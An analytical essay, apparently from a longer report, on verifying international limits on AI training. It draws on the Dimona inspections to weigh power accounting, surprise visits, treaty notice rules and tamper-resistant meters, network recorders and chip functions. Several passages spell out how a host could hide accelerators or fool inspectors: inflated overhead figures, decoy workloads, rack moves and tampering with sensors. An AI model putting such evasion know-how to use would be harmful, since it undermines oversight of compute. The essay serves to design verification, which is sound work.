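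Inspectors have to compare the same quantities. The electricity crossing the site boundary also runs pumps, fans and lights, and some of that becomes heat too. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates the size of AI data centers, assumes by default that a site's total peak power is 1.2 times its IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others. If the invented facility draws 210 megawatts in total, a ratio of 1.4 gives the declared IT power of 150 megawatts. A ratio of 1.2 gives 175 megawatts, and the extra 25 could run almost 17,000 more accelerators. A host could therefore report its total power truthfully and still hide accelerators by overstating the overhead. Separate readings of the power entering the halls would reveal the discrepancy.

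Comparing the electricity used with the heat removed is also worth little if the host supplies every figure, as at Dimona. In a modern building, one management system may log the electricity, water flow and temperatures, and someone can falsify the entries so that they still balance. At least one figure has to come from another source, such as a meter that belongs to the inspectors.

A utility's bills can help, though less where the state owns the utility, because the state is then both the host and the source of the bills. Water bills may also help. Removing all 150 megawatts of heat by evaporation would use about 5,400 tonnes of water a day, so the host could not easily explain a much smaller or larger supply at a site that relies on evaporative cooling.

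### What a 5 percent error could hide

Inspectors can be wrong about power even when nobody is cheating. If their thermometers misread a 10-degree rise by half a degree, their heat estimate is off by 5 percent. For the invented facility, that is 7.5 megawatts, enough for 5,000 accelerators.

So far, each accelerator in the invented facility has sustained 10^15 operations a second. Suppose the 5,000 hidden ones reach only 40 percent of that, because their operators have to work around the concealment. In 90 days they perform

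5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The hidden accelerators would pass that threshold in about 58 days. They would reach the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, in about a year and seven months. These thresholds determine which developers have extra duties and do not limit training, but a treaty might well use similar numbers.

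Whether 5 percent is accurate enough depends on the limit and on how often inspectors can check by other means. With an error of 1 percent, the unexplained power would be enough to run 1,000 accelerators. Even if each ran at the full 10^15 operations a second, they would need about three years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, but under four months for one of 10^25. An agreement with the lower limit would need much better metering or other evidence about the remaining accelerators.

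Taking more readings reduces random errors, but it does not correct a thermometer that always reads half a degree low. Inspectors would have to calibrate the sensors or compare them with others of a different kind. They should also report the error along with the result. "The power records agree" could mean agreement to within 1.5 megawatts or to within 15, and with a 15-megawatt error, a tenth of the facility's power use could go undetected.

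### Estimating power from satellite images

Outsiders can estimate a data center's power without the host's records because most of the cooling equipment at large AI sites stands outdoors. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling in satellite images, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans or the units. It estimates each unit's capacity with a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then multiplies that capacity by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat that doesn't come from computing equipment.

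At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 9,100 kilograms a second. The standard industry conversion, which assumes the water cools by about 5.6 degrees Celsius in the towers, gives 212 megawatts. The two figures are close, but both describe how much heat the towers can remove, and the building may not use all of that capacity.

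Epoch AI reports that, based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's estimate. Where reference values were available, the model's estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of them. However, Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those same values, so this range may somewhat understate the error. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

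For a facility estimated at 150 megawatts, an uncertainty factor of 1.4 means the true figure could be anywhere from 107 to 210 megawatts. A host could have 40,000 undeclared accelerators there without contradicting the estimate. Satellite images could therefore expose a site twice its declared size, but they would not help find one extra hall of 10,000 accelerators if its cooling equipment blended in with the rest.

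Mistaking one type of cooling for another leads to much larger errors. Epoch AI first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

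Combining several kinds of evidence helps in estimating a data center's power. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147 as the most trustworthy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses similar methods to estimate the IT power of a data center in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, based on satellite images, the cooling model and the company's disclosures. No foreign inspector had to enter the site, but the disclosures are still the host's own statements.

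### Generators, batteries and mixed loads

The power a site draws from the grid understates its total supply if the site also generates its own electricity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines after public complaints.

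The same report estimated that a new substation at Colossus, which brings high-voltage power into the site, could supply about 150 megawatts, based on its size. The local utility's plans confirmed this. A substation or turbine shows how much power is available, but images rarely show how much is being used. The Federation of American Scientists therefore considers satellite images better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site. Inspectors of a site with its own turbines would also need to know how much gas the site burned.

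Batteries can hide less electricity use than turbines because they have to recharge. Running 5,000 accelerators for 90 days takes about 16,200 megawatt-hours, and any battery that supplied them would have to draw at least that much over the same period. A battery can still mislead inspectors who take a single reading, and it can smooth out swings in demand that might have indicated what kind of job was running. Inspectors should therefore ask for total energy use over weeks, as well as power at particular moments.

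Even accurate power totals are hard to interpret when the supply also feeds other equipment. The 7.5 megawatts in the earlier calculation could run 70 racks of accelerators, or 750 ordinary racks at 10 kilowatts each, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes as common. If the host says the power goes to ordinary racks, inspectors can count them. Checking the host's explanation is much harder if the supply also feeds a factory or military base that inspectors have no right to enter.

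### Quantity and purpose

Inspectors have to convert even a perfect power figure into computing, and the conversion depends on the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the 170 megawatts at Huawei's site support the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. The invented facility gets almost the same peak performance from 1.5 kilowatts. A host that replaced its accelerators with more efficient ones could do 40 percent more computing with no change in its power or cooling records, so inspectors also have to identify the chips.

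It is much harder to tell from power use what the computing is for. The 1966 team faced a similar problem with the reactor, because heat output indicates how much plutonium a reactor has made but not what its owner wants it for. How long the fuel stays in is a better clue. Fuel removed early contains plutonium well suited to weapons, and the plutonium becomes less suitable the longer the fuel stays in. The hosts said they were aiming for at least 1,200 megawatt-days per tonne, and the team took this as evidence against a weapons purpose. But the 33 fuel elements the hosts had removed that January averaged only 530. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin consider 400 to 1,000 typical for a reactor making plutonium for weapons.

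The hosts' innocent explanation was that they were raising the exposure in steps to make sure the fuel could withstand it. The team accepted their plan to raise exposure as evidence of a peaceful purpose, although the fuel removed so far would have suited a weapons program just as well. A data center's power log gives inspectors even less evidence of purpose, since drawing 150 megawatts for twelve days leaves the same total on the meter whether the site is training a forbidden model or answering users' questions.

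## Short-notice access

Inspectors will catch a forbidden activity if they reach it before the host has made it look permitted, so the notice they give has to be shorter than the host's conversion time. A day's notice is short enough if the host needs a week to rearrange a hall, but a host that needs only ten minutes can do it while the inspectors are signing in at the gate. The notice period begins when the host learns of the inspection, which may be before the official announcement if somebody leaks the plan.

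### Four months to arrange one day

The Americans who scheduled the Dimona visits thought mostly about how long Israel would need to build something new. The 1964 team estimated that Israel would need two or three years to make a first nuclear device after deciding to do so. American inspectors also warned in the mid-1960s that Israel could add a separation plant within 12 to 18 months, according to Cohen and Burr. Visits every six months would make sense on those estimates, because one would probably catch construction in progress. But Israel needed much less time to prepare for a visit, and the schedule gave it far more time than it needed.

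In late September 1964, the State Department instructed Spencer Barnes, the deputy chief of its Tel Aviv embassy, to offer Prime Minister Eshkol two sets of dates in October. Eshkol kept putting off the meeting. According to Jewish Virtual Library, when Ambassador Barbour raised the matter in mid-October, Eshkol answered wearily that he had too many troubles. Rodger Davies, who ran the department's Near Eastern office, thought the excuses were flimsy. *Israel's Request to Defer Inspection of the Dimona Reactor* (Davies, 1964) listed three: first, Eshkol's eye operation; then domestic politics, with a promise of a firm date by 1 November; and finally, the private request to wait until after Israel's 1965 election.

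Washington added a month to the delay. President Johnson was also running for election, and Bundy (1964), his national security adviser, told the secretary of state that Johnson would not decide until after the vote. Bundy also suggested postponing any further approach to Israel until then. Davies wanted to answer before the American election on 3 November and to warn Israel that a refusal could put its aid in question. His superiors chose Barbour's compromise instead. On 25 November the State Department asked for a visit within weeks. In return, it offered to consider waiving the next six-monthly visit if the findings were satisfactory, and to wait until after the Israeli election to tell Nasser the results.

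Around 6 December, Eshkol chose the weekend of 30 January for the visit, adding, "We cannot build a nuclear weapon in two months." The State Department was "naturally unhappy" with the date but accepted it. His remark did not reassure the department, given its experts' estimate of how much plutonium Israel could make by the end of 1965. Eshkol resigned on 15 December, and officials worried that he might back out again, but he soon formed a new government and the visit went ahead.

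The visit had taken four months to arrange, and Israel had known the date for eight weeks. Eshkol's remark may well have been true, but eight weeks was ample time to prepare the site for visitors. Cohen and Burr write that Dimona's staff spent weeks before each visit making the deception believable. They don't say how the staff divided that time among tasks, so it is hard to tell which preparations a shorter notice would have disrupted.

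Eshkol probably delayed because of his political fight with Ben-Gurion, not to prepare. Jewish Virtual Library concludes that this political concern was real and that the deception was working well enough without a postponement. The delay still benefited the project. The United States got two visits from January 1964 to January 1966, when a visit every six months would have meant five. The date had also become a bargaining point. Davies noticed that Israel had tended to agree to visits when it wanted something from Washington, such as Hawk missiles in 1962 or tanks in 1964.

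Later, urgency did little to speed up access. In February 1967, Rusk told Barbour that Israel might be much closer to a nuclear weapon than Washington had supposed, which made it more urgent to get Eshkol's answer about a visit (Rusk 1967, *Rusk Concerned About Israel's Nuclear Capability*). The team arrived about two months later.

### Conversion times at a data center

The times below are rough estimates for the invented facility. The last two columns show whether the host could finish the change before inspectors arrived.

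| What the host has to change | Rough conversion time | Finished within 24 hours? | Finished within 2 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workload on any number of accelerators | Minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Who is on shift and what they have been told | Hours | Yes | Partly |
| The position of one or two racks | Hours | Yes | Probably not |
| The position of 140 racks (10,000 accelerators) | About a week | No | No |
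| Power feeds and cooling pipes for a 15-megawatt hall | Months | No | No |
| A building or a substation | A year or more | No | No |

The estimate of a week to move 140 racks assumes that crews disconnect, move and reconnect 20 a day. A host with more crews might need only two or three days, so an agreement that gave three days' notice could allow it to finish before inspectors arrive.

Short notice works best against things that a host sets out for a visit and puts away afterwards, such as replica servers. In the alleged smuggling scheme, people relabeled replicas before a government inspection, so they evidently knew it was coming. Short notice also makes it harder for a host to control who is on shift when inspectors arrive. A team that turned up at Dimona on a Tuesday would have met some of the people the hosts kept away by scheduling visits on Saturdays.

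It does little against a decoy workload, which a host can start within minutes. For that, inspectors need instruments the host doesn't control.

Short-notice access also does little against permanent concealment. If the host walled off a hall when it built the site, it has nothing to convert before a visit. The plant under Dimona was mostly hidden this way. But if Hersh's story about the elevators is right, the hosts had to brick over the entrance before each visit, and an unannounced team might have found it open. Inspectors who suspect permanent concealment should therefore look for the parts that people use regularly, such as doors, loading bays and staff entrances, because a host is most likely to change those for a visit.

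### The odds of catching something

Suppose a forbidden activity is visible a quarter of the time, and inspectors always recognize it if they arrive while it is visible. A single visit at a random moment then has a 25 percent chance of catching it. The chance that six random visits all miss it is 0.75^6, so the chance that at least one catches it is

1 − 0.75^6 ≈ 82 percent.

It takes eleven visits to pass 95 percent.

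Advance notice can eliminate this advantage. If the host always learns of a visit in time to hide the activity, each visit has almost no chance of detecting it, and six visits are hardly better than one. If the host gets useful warning before only four visits out of five, the chance of detection still falls from 25 percent to 5 percent per visit, and to about 26 percent over six visits.

A large training run could also take much less time than the quarter assumed above. The invented facility's run of 10^26 operations takes twelve days, or 3.2 percent of a year, so there is an 18 percent chance that at least one of six random visits would fall within it. If the host spread the run over four months on a tenth of its accelerators, the chance would rise to 90 percent. Random visits are therefore much more likely to catch slow violations than fast ones.

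Even 90 percent is too high if inspectors can't recognize a forbidden run in progress. If they recognized the activity in the first example only half the time, six visits would have a 55 percent chance of catching it instead of 82 percent. The chance could be far lower for workloads, which are hard to identify by sight. These odds apply best to physical arrangements, such as racks that the host moves out of sight for visits.

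The visits also have to be unpredictable throughout the year. If an agreement allowed six and inspectors had used them all by October, the host would know that no visit was coming for the next three months. One remedy is to draw lots every day, with a 6 in 365 chance of a visit. The number of visits would then vary from year to year, but the host could never be sure that the year's visits were over.

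Announced visits can still slow a host's forbidden work. If the host had to stop that work for two weeks around each of six visits a year, it would lose twelve weeks annually.

Surprise visits need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections, including surprise ones, as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously. Six visits a year to each of 100 large data centers would total 600. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, so an international agency could manage 600 visits. Hiring inspectors may be harder. The same researchers put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

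*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes remote video inspections to confirm where restricted chips are, possibly as a follow-up to an earlier visit in person. Inspectors would not have to travel, so they could in principle call with a few minutes' warning. According to the paper, video is less robust than being there and would need safeguards against spoofing. A host holding the camera also decides where it points, unless inspectors can direct it.

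### Notice periods in existing treaties

Three existing or recent arrangements illustrate what states have accepted. The Additional Protocol is a set of stronger inspection rules that states can add to their basic agreement with the IAEA. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of another. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026.

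| Arrangement | Minimum notice | What happens next | Who can start an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or 2 hours for another place on a site where inspectors are already working | Inspectors enter when the notice ends | The IAEA |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team lands | The host may take up to 108 hours after landing to let the team in | Any member state |
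| New START | 32 hours before the team lands | The team names the base only after landing | Either party, up to 18 times a year |

The Additional Protocol lets inspectors who are already on a site request access to another part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. This rule would suit data centers well, because inspectors counting racks in one hall could ask to see another before anyone had time to move much.

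The convention's twelve hours and the further 108 hours together give a host up to five days before inspectors get inside. Exit monitoring partly makes up for this delay. Within twelve hours of the team's landing, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, and inspectors can take over the monitoring when they get there. Five days may be too short to remove all traces of a chemical weapon, but accelerators leave no residue, and crews could move many racks between halls without passing an exit. An AI agreement based on these rules would need to get inspectors inside sooner, or at least seal the doors between halls.

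Under New START, inspectors gave more notice before landing but withheld the name of the base. Once they named it, the host had to restrict the movement of certain equipment there until the inspection began. Both rules would transfer easily to AI. A host with thirty large data centers would have to prepare all of them for one visit, and a ban on moving racks would begin before inspectors reached the site. A ban on changing workloads would be harder to enforce, because inspectors outside the building couldn't tell whether the host was complying.

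*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that no state has ever used the convention's right to a challenge inspection. One explanation is that states are reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful patron. An accuser may also have to reveal something about its sources to make a convincing case. And if inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect gets a clean report. The paper still proposes following the convention's short-notice rule when searching for secret AI research, to guard against tip-offs from people inside the country.

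### Automatic triggers

The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would not depend on an accusation. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, another group at the same Uppsala University project, measures how much automatic inspection rights contribute to a treaty's strength on paper. It scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including how deep inspectors' access goes and whether a state can delay or reject an inspection. START I came first with 58.69 and New START second with 56.84. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.82.

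Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than those on less dangerous ones. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the exceptions better than the weapons' danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand tough checks of each other, whereas agreements among many states tend to have weaker checks. They conclude that access and triggers matter most because they determine whether verification can work when a state is most likely to cheat.

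The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, and they describe a treaty's rules rather than its results. New START, for example, is one of the strongest treaties on the list, but it had no inspections for its last six years. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

Wan and colleagues expect that, for AI, reporting rules and triggers will be easier to introduce than deep access to models and training data. A trigger would need a threshold. Suppose a monitoring network takes one power reading a week from each of 100 data centers, or 5,200 readings a year. If 1 percent of honest readings look abnormal, they will trigger about 52 needless inspections a year. A looser threshold that flags only 0.1 percent would cut this to about five, but would let larger violations through. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to future work.

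A triggered inspection also tends to come too late to catch a workload. The job that caused the anomaly may have finished by the time inspectors arrive, and the host will usually know what it did to attract attention. Triggered inspections are more useful for investigating lasting changes, such as a hall that starts drawing more power than its declared equipment can account for.

### Objections and possible replies

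States have long suspected inspectors of spying. Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed several arms control agreements during the Cold War, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The 1963 treaty therefore did not ban underground tests, and each side relied on its own intelligence to verify the ban on other tests. A demand for surprise visits to data centers could likewise narrow an agreement's scope or prevent an agreement.

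Short notice worsens the spying problem by giving an honest host less time to cover its secrets. Notice should therefore be long enough to cover screens and labels but too short to move racks. Two hours might work if the host had rehearsed, with covers ready and a shielding plan agreed in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, and possibly only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. That would protect secrets well, but inspectors would no longer search for undeclared halls. Building AI data centers away from sensitive military sites would also help, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such a rule as highly feasible within one or two years.

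A rival could also use inspections to disrupt a competitor's work. New START limited this with an annual quota, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its executive council stop a frivolous or abusive request by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. A quota is simpler, although it should be large enough for inspectors to keep some visits in reserve. A vote gives the suspect's friends a chance to protect it, but a three-quarters majority is hard to reach.

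A right to inspect is useless if inspectors can't enter the country. In August 2022, Russia withdrew its sites from New START inspections. Whatever its real motive, it justified the withdrawal by arguing that Western visa and flight restrictions prevented its own inspectors from traveling to the United States. The Additional Protocol deals with visas in advance by requiring states to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. An AI agreement could do the same and name the airports and aircraft that inspectors may use, including during a dispute.

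Resident inspectors avoid most of the travel. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left its gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Residents at a data center could reach a hall within minutes and would notice racks arriving or leaving. They could not see a workload change, and a state would never station them beside a facility it had not declared. Stationing thirty people at each of 100 data centers would also require 3,000 inspectors. It would be cheaper to base a smaller team in each region with several large sites, close enough to arrive within two hours.

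A host can still delay inspectors at the gate without refusing anything. Eshkol offered the 1965 team a visit from noon on Friday to Saturday evening, but the hosts cut it to part of Saturday without formally withdrawing the invitation.

An agreement can discourage delay by treating it as a finding. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The first option is risky for short delays, since a fire alarm or a security alert can hold up an honest host. Under the second, the parties don't have to guess why the host delayed. American officials spent weeks trying to learn why Eshkol wanted to postpone a visit, and they seem to have guessed wrong.

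Inspectors could report what a delay gave the host time to do. If a host kept them waiting for three hours, they would write that it had time to change every workload in the building but not to move 140 racks. They could still rely on their rack count, but they would mark the workloads as unverified unless they had records from before they arrived.

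## Instruments the host does not control

At its first meeting in Israel, on Thursday 20 April 1967, the American team asked for permission to take smears at Dimona. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's report, De-Shalit consulted someone and refused two days later, at a morning meeting at Dimona, citing the original ban on instruments, photographs and sampling. By then the team had little chance to raise the matter with Washington.

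Kintner remembered easier rules. When Cohen and Miller asked him in an interview whether the hosts had permitted equipment such as the Geiger counter he took into the tank area, he said yes. However, the dates of his visits are uncertain. According to notes to the interview, Culler and Pleat, the colleagues he recalled, served together only in 1967 and 1968, which would place him on the visit when De-Shalit barred instruments. But State Department cables list him on the 1969 team. He also remembered a site in full operation, which does not fit the 1967 team's Saturday visit, so he was probably not there in 1967.

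The hosts may have relaxed the rule by 1968, or they may have regarded a Geiger counter as ordinary safety equipment. Kintner may also have misremembered. It is therefore unclear whether Israel had a firm rule against instruments or cited one only when a request looked dangerous. An agreement on data centers can avoid that doubt by listing the permitted instruments in advance.

### Smears at Dimona and in Tehran

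A Geiger counter could not replace the smears, because it detects radiation without identifying the source. A laboratory can find tiny particles of uranium or plutonium in a smear and measure their isotopes, the variants of an element that differ in weight. When people separate plutonium, a few particles tend to escape on shoes, clothing and tools.

A trace of plutonium alone would not have proved much at Dimona, because the hosts had declared laboratories equipped for plutonium work. The hosts would have found it harder to explain traces in a stairwell far from those laboratories, or plutonium whose isotopes did not match the declared material.

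Smears can detect nuclear material even after a host has altered a building, as the IAEA found in Tehran in 2003. Iran had told the agency that it had never used nuclear material to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors first saw the Kalaye Electric workshop in March, but Iran did not let them take smears until August, after it had considerably renovated the workshop. The smears still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted testing centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop. It blamed the highly enriched particles on contaminated second-hand parts from abroad, and later analysis largely supported that explanation. The smears were good evidence that Iran's declaration was wrong, but they did not establish exactly what had happened.

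Detection would have been harder at Dimona than at Kalaye Electric, where inspectors wiped surfaces in the same building that had housed the tests. Inspectors at Dimona would have wiped rooms above a plant they could not enter, which may have had its own changing rooms and ventilation. Laboratories in 1967 were probably less sensitive too. Clean smears would have been weak evidence that no plant existed, but the hosts could not have been sure the smears would be clean.

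### Recording computation as it happens

Computation leaves almost no trace, and accelerators keep no lasting record of a finished job. Storage drives may keep logs or old copies of a model, but a host can erase or remove them before a visit.

Some device therefore has to record the work as it happens. An inspector carries a Geiger counter in and out on the same day, but this recorder has to stay in the host's building between visits, where the host's staff could tamper with it and it might collect the host's secrets.

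| Instrument | What it measures | Where it sits | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and coolant meters | Power used and heat removed | On the cables and pipes entering each hall | The rhythm of a job, if readings are frequent |
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone opened, moved or entered something | On doors, racks and the housings of other instruments | Faces, layouts and any screens in view |
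| Network recorders | Data crossing a link | At the edge of the site, or around a group of racks | The amount and timing of traffic, and its contents if the device leaks |
| Functions built into chips | What a chip computes | Inside the accelerator | Potentially everything the chip handles |
| Jointly trusted data center | Whether recorded work fits its description | At a neutral site or in a guarded room at the host's | Models and user data, if more than a verdict gets out |

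### Meters, seals and cameras

Meters are the instruments that inspectors could install soonest. With their own meters on the power and the coolant, inspectors could check the heat balance without relying on the host's figures. They could also compare the actual power draw with what the declared chips should need, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls power accounting.

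Industrial suppliers sell ordinary current sensors that clamp around a cable and ultrasonic flow meters that clamp around a pipe, so inspectors would not have to cut into either. Nobody appears to have published a trial of such meters in an AI data center whose operator was trying to defeat them. A host could also supply a hall with power or coolant through an unmetered cable or pipe, so inspectors would still need to trace the connections.

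Hourly totals are enough to compare energy use with the declared number of accelerators, but more frequent readings could reveal much more. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a demonstration in which an AI inspector built by Hausenloy and Li used records of accelerators' power, activity, memory, clock speed and temperature. It classified jobs as training or serving users and judged the size of the model. Those records came from more than a power meter, and a host could falsify readings that its own chips supply. Still, even an honest host would have reason to object to second-by-second metering. One compromise would be to store detailed readings under seal at the site and send out only the totals.

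Seals reveal that somebody has opened a door or a housing, but not what they did inside. The IAEA has used seals and cameras at nuclear sites for decades, so the technology is mature. Data centers would be awkward places for seals because staff constantly repair the machines. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of one unexpected failure for every 50,000 hours that a GPU runs, based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. The invented facility would then have

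100,000 × 24 ÷ 50,000 = 48 failures a day.

If every server had a seal, staff would break many seals each day during repairs, even though they can fix some failures by restarting a machine. Inspectors could more easily seal spare cable ports and the housings of their own instruments, and use cameras to watch hall doors and repairs. The cameras could face away from screens, and the recordings could stay at the site unless inspectors needed them to explain a broken seal.

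Cankaya treats seals and cameras as one layer of protection. He doubts that anyone will soon make equipment that can resist tampering by a highly capable state with unlimited time alone with it. He therefore expects people or sensors to watch the instruments continuously. He would also record who enters a data center and which machines they touch.

### Recorders on network links

Cankaya and colleagues would put network recorders at the edge of the data center to hash the traffic for later recomputation. But a recorder's position determines how much of the work it can capture.

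Baker and colleagues judge that it would be very difficult to add recorders to the links between individual chips and their memory, or between one chip and another. Recorders on the links between servers or racks look easier to add, but they capture less of the computation.

As a middle course, Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around a group of a few hundred accelerators. In the invented facility, each group would be four racks holding about 284 accelerators, and there would be 350 groups. A group that size can serve a large model by itself. The heaviest traffic would stay inside the group, while users' requests and the model's answers would pass through a recorder at the boundary.

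Training is harder to monitor this way because accelerators throughout the facility keep exchanging results. Inspectors could put the boundary around the whole training cluster, but that would leave most of the work unrecorded. Or they could put recorders on the fast links inside it and keep random samples of the traffic. Whether sampling would work depends partly on optical splitters, simple glass parts that divide the light in a fiber between two cables. Each splitter weakens the signal, and engineers at Amodo Design are testing whether the fastest links can tolerate the loss.

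Recorders already run on ordinary high-speed networks. The German stock exchange operator uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* reports that similar equipment can handle 800 gigabits a second or more, and that mid-range programmable chips can compute hashes at that speed. But a stock exchange monitors its own network with equipment it trusts, and a recorder for use between rival states still needs a hardware test.

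A recorder is also useless if data can leave by another route, such as a hidden cable, a radio transmitter or a signal sent along the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters, shielding and jamming could hold such channels below about a kilobit a second, but that stopping them completely is unrealistic. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave the building, but more than ten megabytes could still get out each day, or several thousand pages of text. These measures would work against the theft or secret export of a model, but a host could still get useful answers out of a forbidden model that stayed inside.

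Inspectors might also test what a machine has in memory at a given moment, which is the closest equivalent to a smear. Their device requests randomly chosen pieces of the data that should be there and times the replies. According to Cankaya's figures, a server reads its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds. Inspectors could also fill the memory with random data, then test samples to confirm that there is no room left for anything else. This would erase a forbidden model instead of exposing it, and the host might have a copy elsewhere.

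Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. Amodo Design has run early experiments on wiping memory, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing alone.

### Functions built into chips

A function inside the accelerator could record the work most directly, because inspectors would not have to infer it from cables or power use. Leading accelerators already support confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's owner during a computation and can give outsiders a signed statement of what software is running. Harack and colleagues think this could quickly be put to use for an important share of AI computing, but they call for more research on whether it can withstand extremely sophisticated attacks.

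New functions, such as the automatic snapshots and receipts in earlier proposals, would take much longer. Harack and colleagues expect that chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part. After the design work, the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of those in use.

A rival government would also have to trust the manufacturer. Nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and companies guard their designs closely. China and the United States would each have obvious reasons to suspect a reporting function in the other's chips. Even a thorough examination might miss a deliberate flaw. Cankaya cites researchers who altered a chip's behavior by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding any circuitry.

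He therefore advises against trying to build advanced chips that rival states can both trust. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest using chip functions and network recorders together, since an attack on one would not necessarily defeat the other. Chip functions seem most useful where the parties already trust the manufacturer, for example when a government regulates its own companies. Rivals could use them as additional evidence but would be unwise to depend on them.

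### A jointly trusted data center

To check recorded work confidentially, the two sides need a place they both trust. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The host would send encrypted data there, computers would test it against the agreed rules, and neither government could read it. The inspectors could also run tests kept secret from the host, so the host could not tailor its records to pass.

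Cankaya would put a smaller version inside the host's data center, so that secrets never leave the site. The audit room would contain three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each group would run the same check on the same data. A result would leave the room only if all three groups produced it.

Checking a large model takes powerful accelerators, which may not be trustworthy. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer that its owner trusts gives the accelerators the inputs but withholds the host's claimed answer, so a compromised accelerator can't simply copy it. The simple computer then compares the accelerators' answer with the host's.

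He suggests that the room might need only three racks. That could be enough to check samples of a model's answers, but checking training would be slow. If each group had one rack of 71 accelerators like those in the invented facility, repeating a segment of 10^23 operations would take about 16 days. A larger room would reduce that time, as would more frequent checkpoints, which make the segments shorter.

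Neither the neutral center nor the audit rooms exist yet. A single neutral center would be easier to guard, but hosts would have to send their most valuable data off-site. Audit rooms would avoid that transfer, but every data center would need its own, and data could leak from any of them.

Cryptography might eventually replace the audit room. A zero-knowledge proof lets a host prove to inspectors that a particular computation produced a particular result without revealing the model or the data. In a test that Cankaya cites, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one accelerator to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. At that rate, proving 300 samples of the same size would take about 67 hours. The largest models would need more time, and researchers have not yet combined these proofs with exact reproduction of an accelerator's rounding.

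### Making a device that both sides can trust

For every instrument in the host's building, inspectors need to know that its readings are true even though the host could tamper with it, and the host needs to know that it is not being used to spy. Either government can settle its own worry by building the instrument itself, but doing so makes the other side's worry worse.

Nuclear researchers have tried to solve this through joint design. CIVET, a system for examining warheads, used simple hardware that both sides could inspect and software that they would develop together. It analyzed radiation measurements that would reveal a weapon's design, but gave inspectors only a yes or no. According to Cankaya, three decades of work on mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties produced nothing more complex than extremely minimal chips. A power meter might be simple enough for joint design,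 but an AI accelerator is not.

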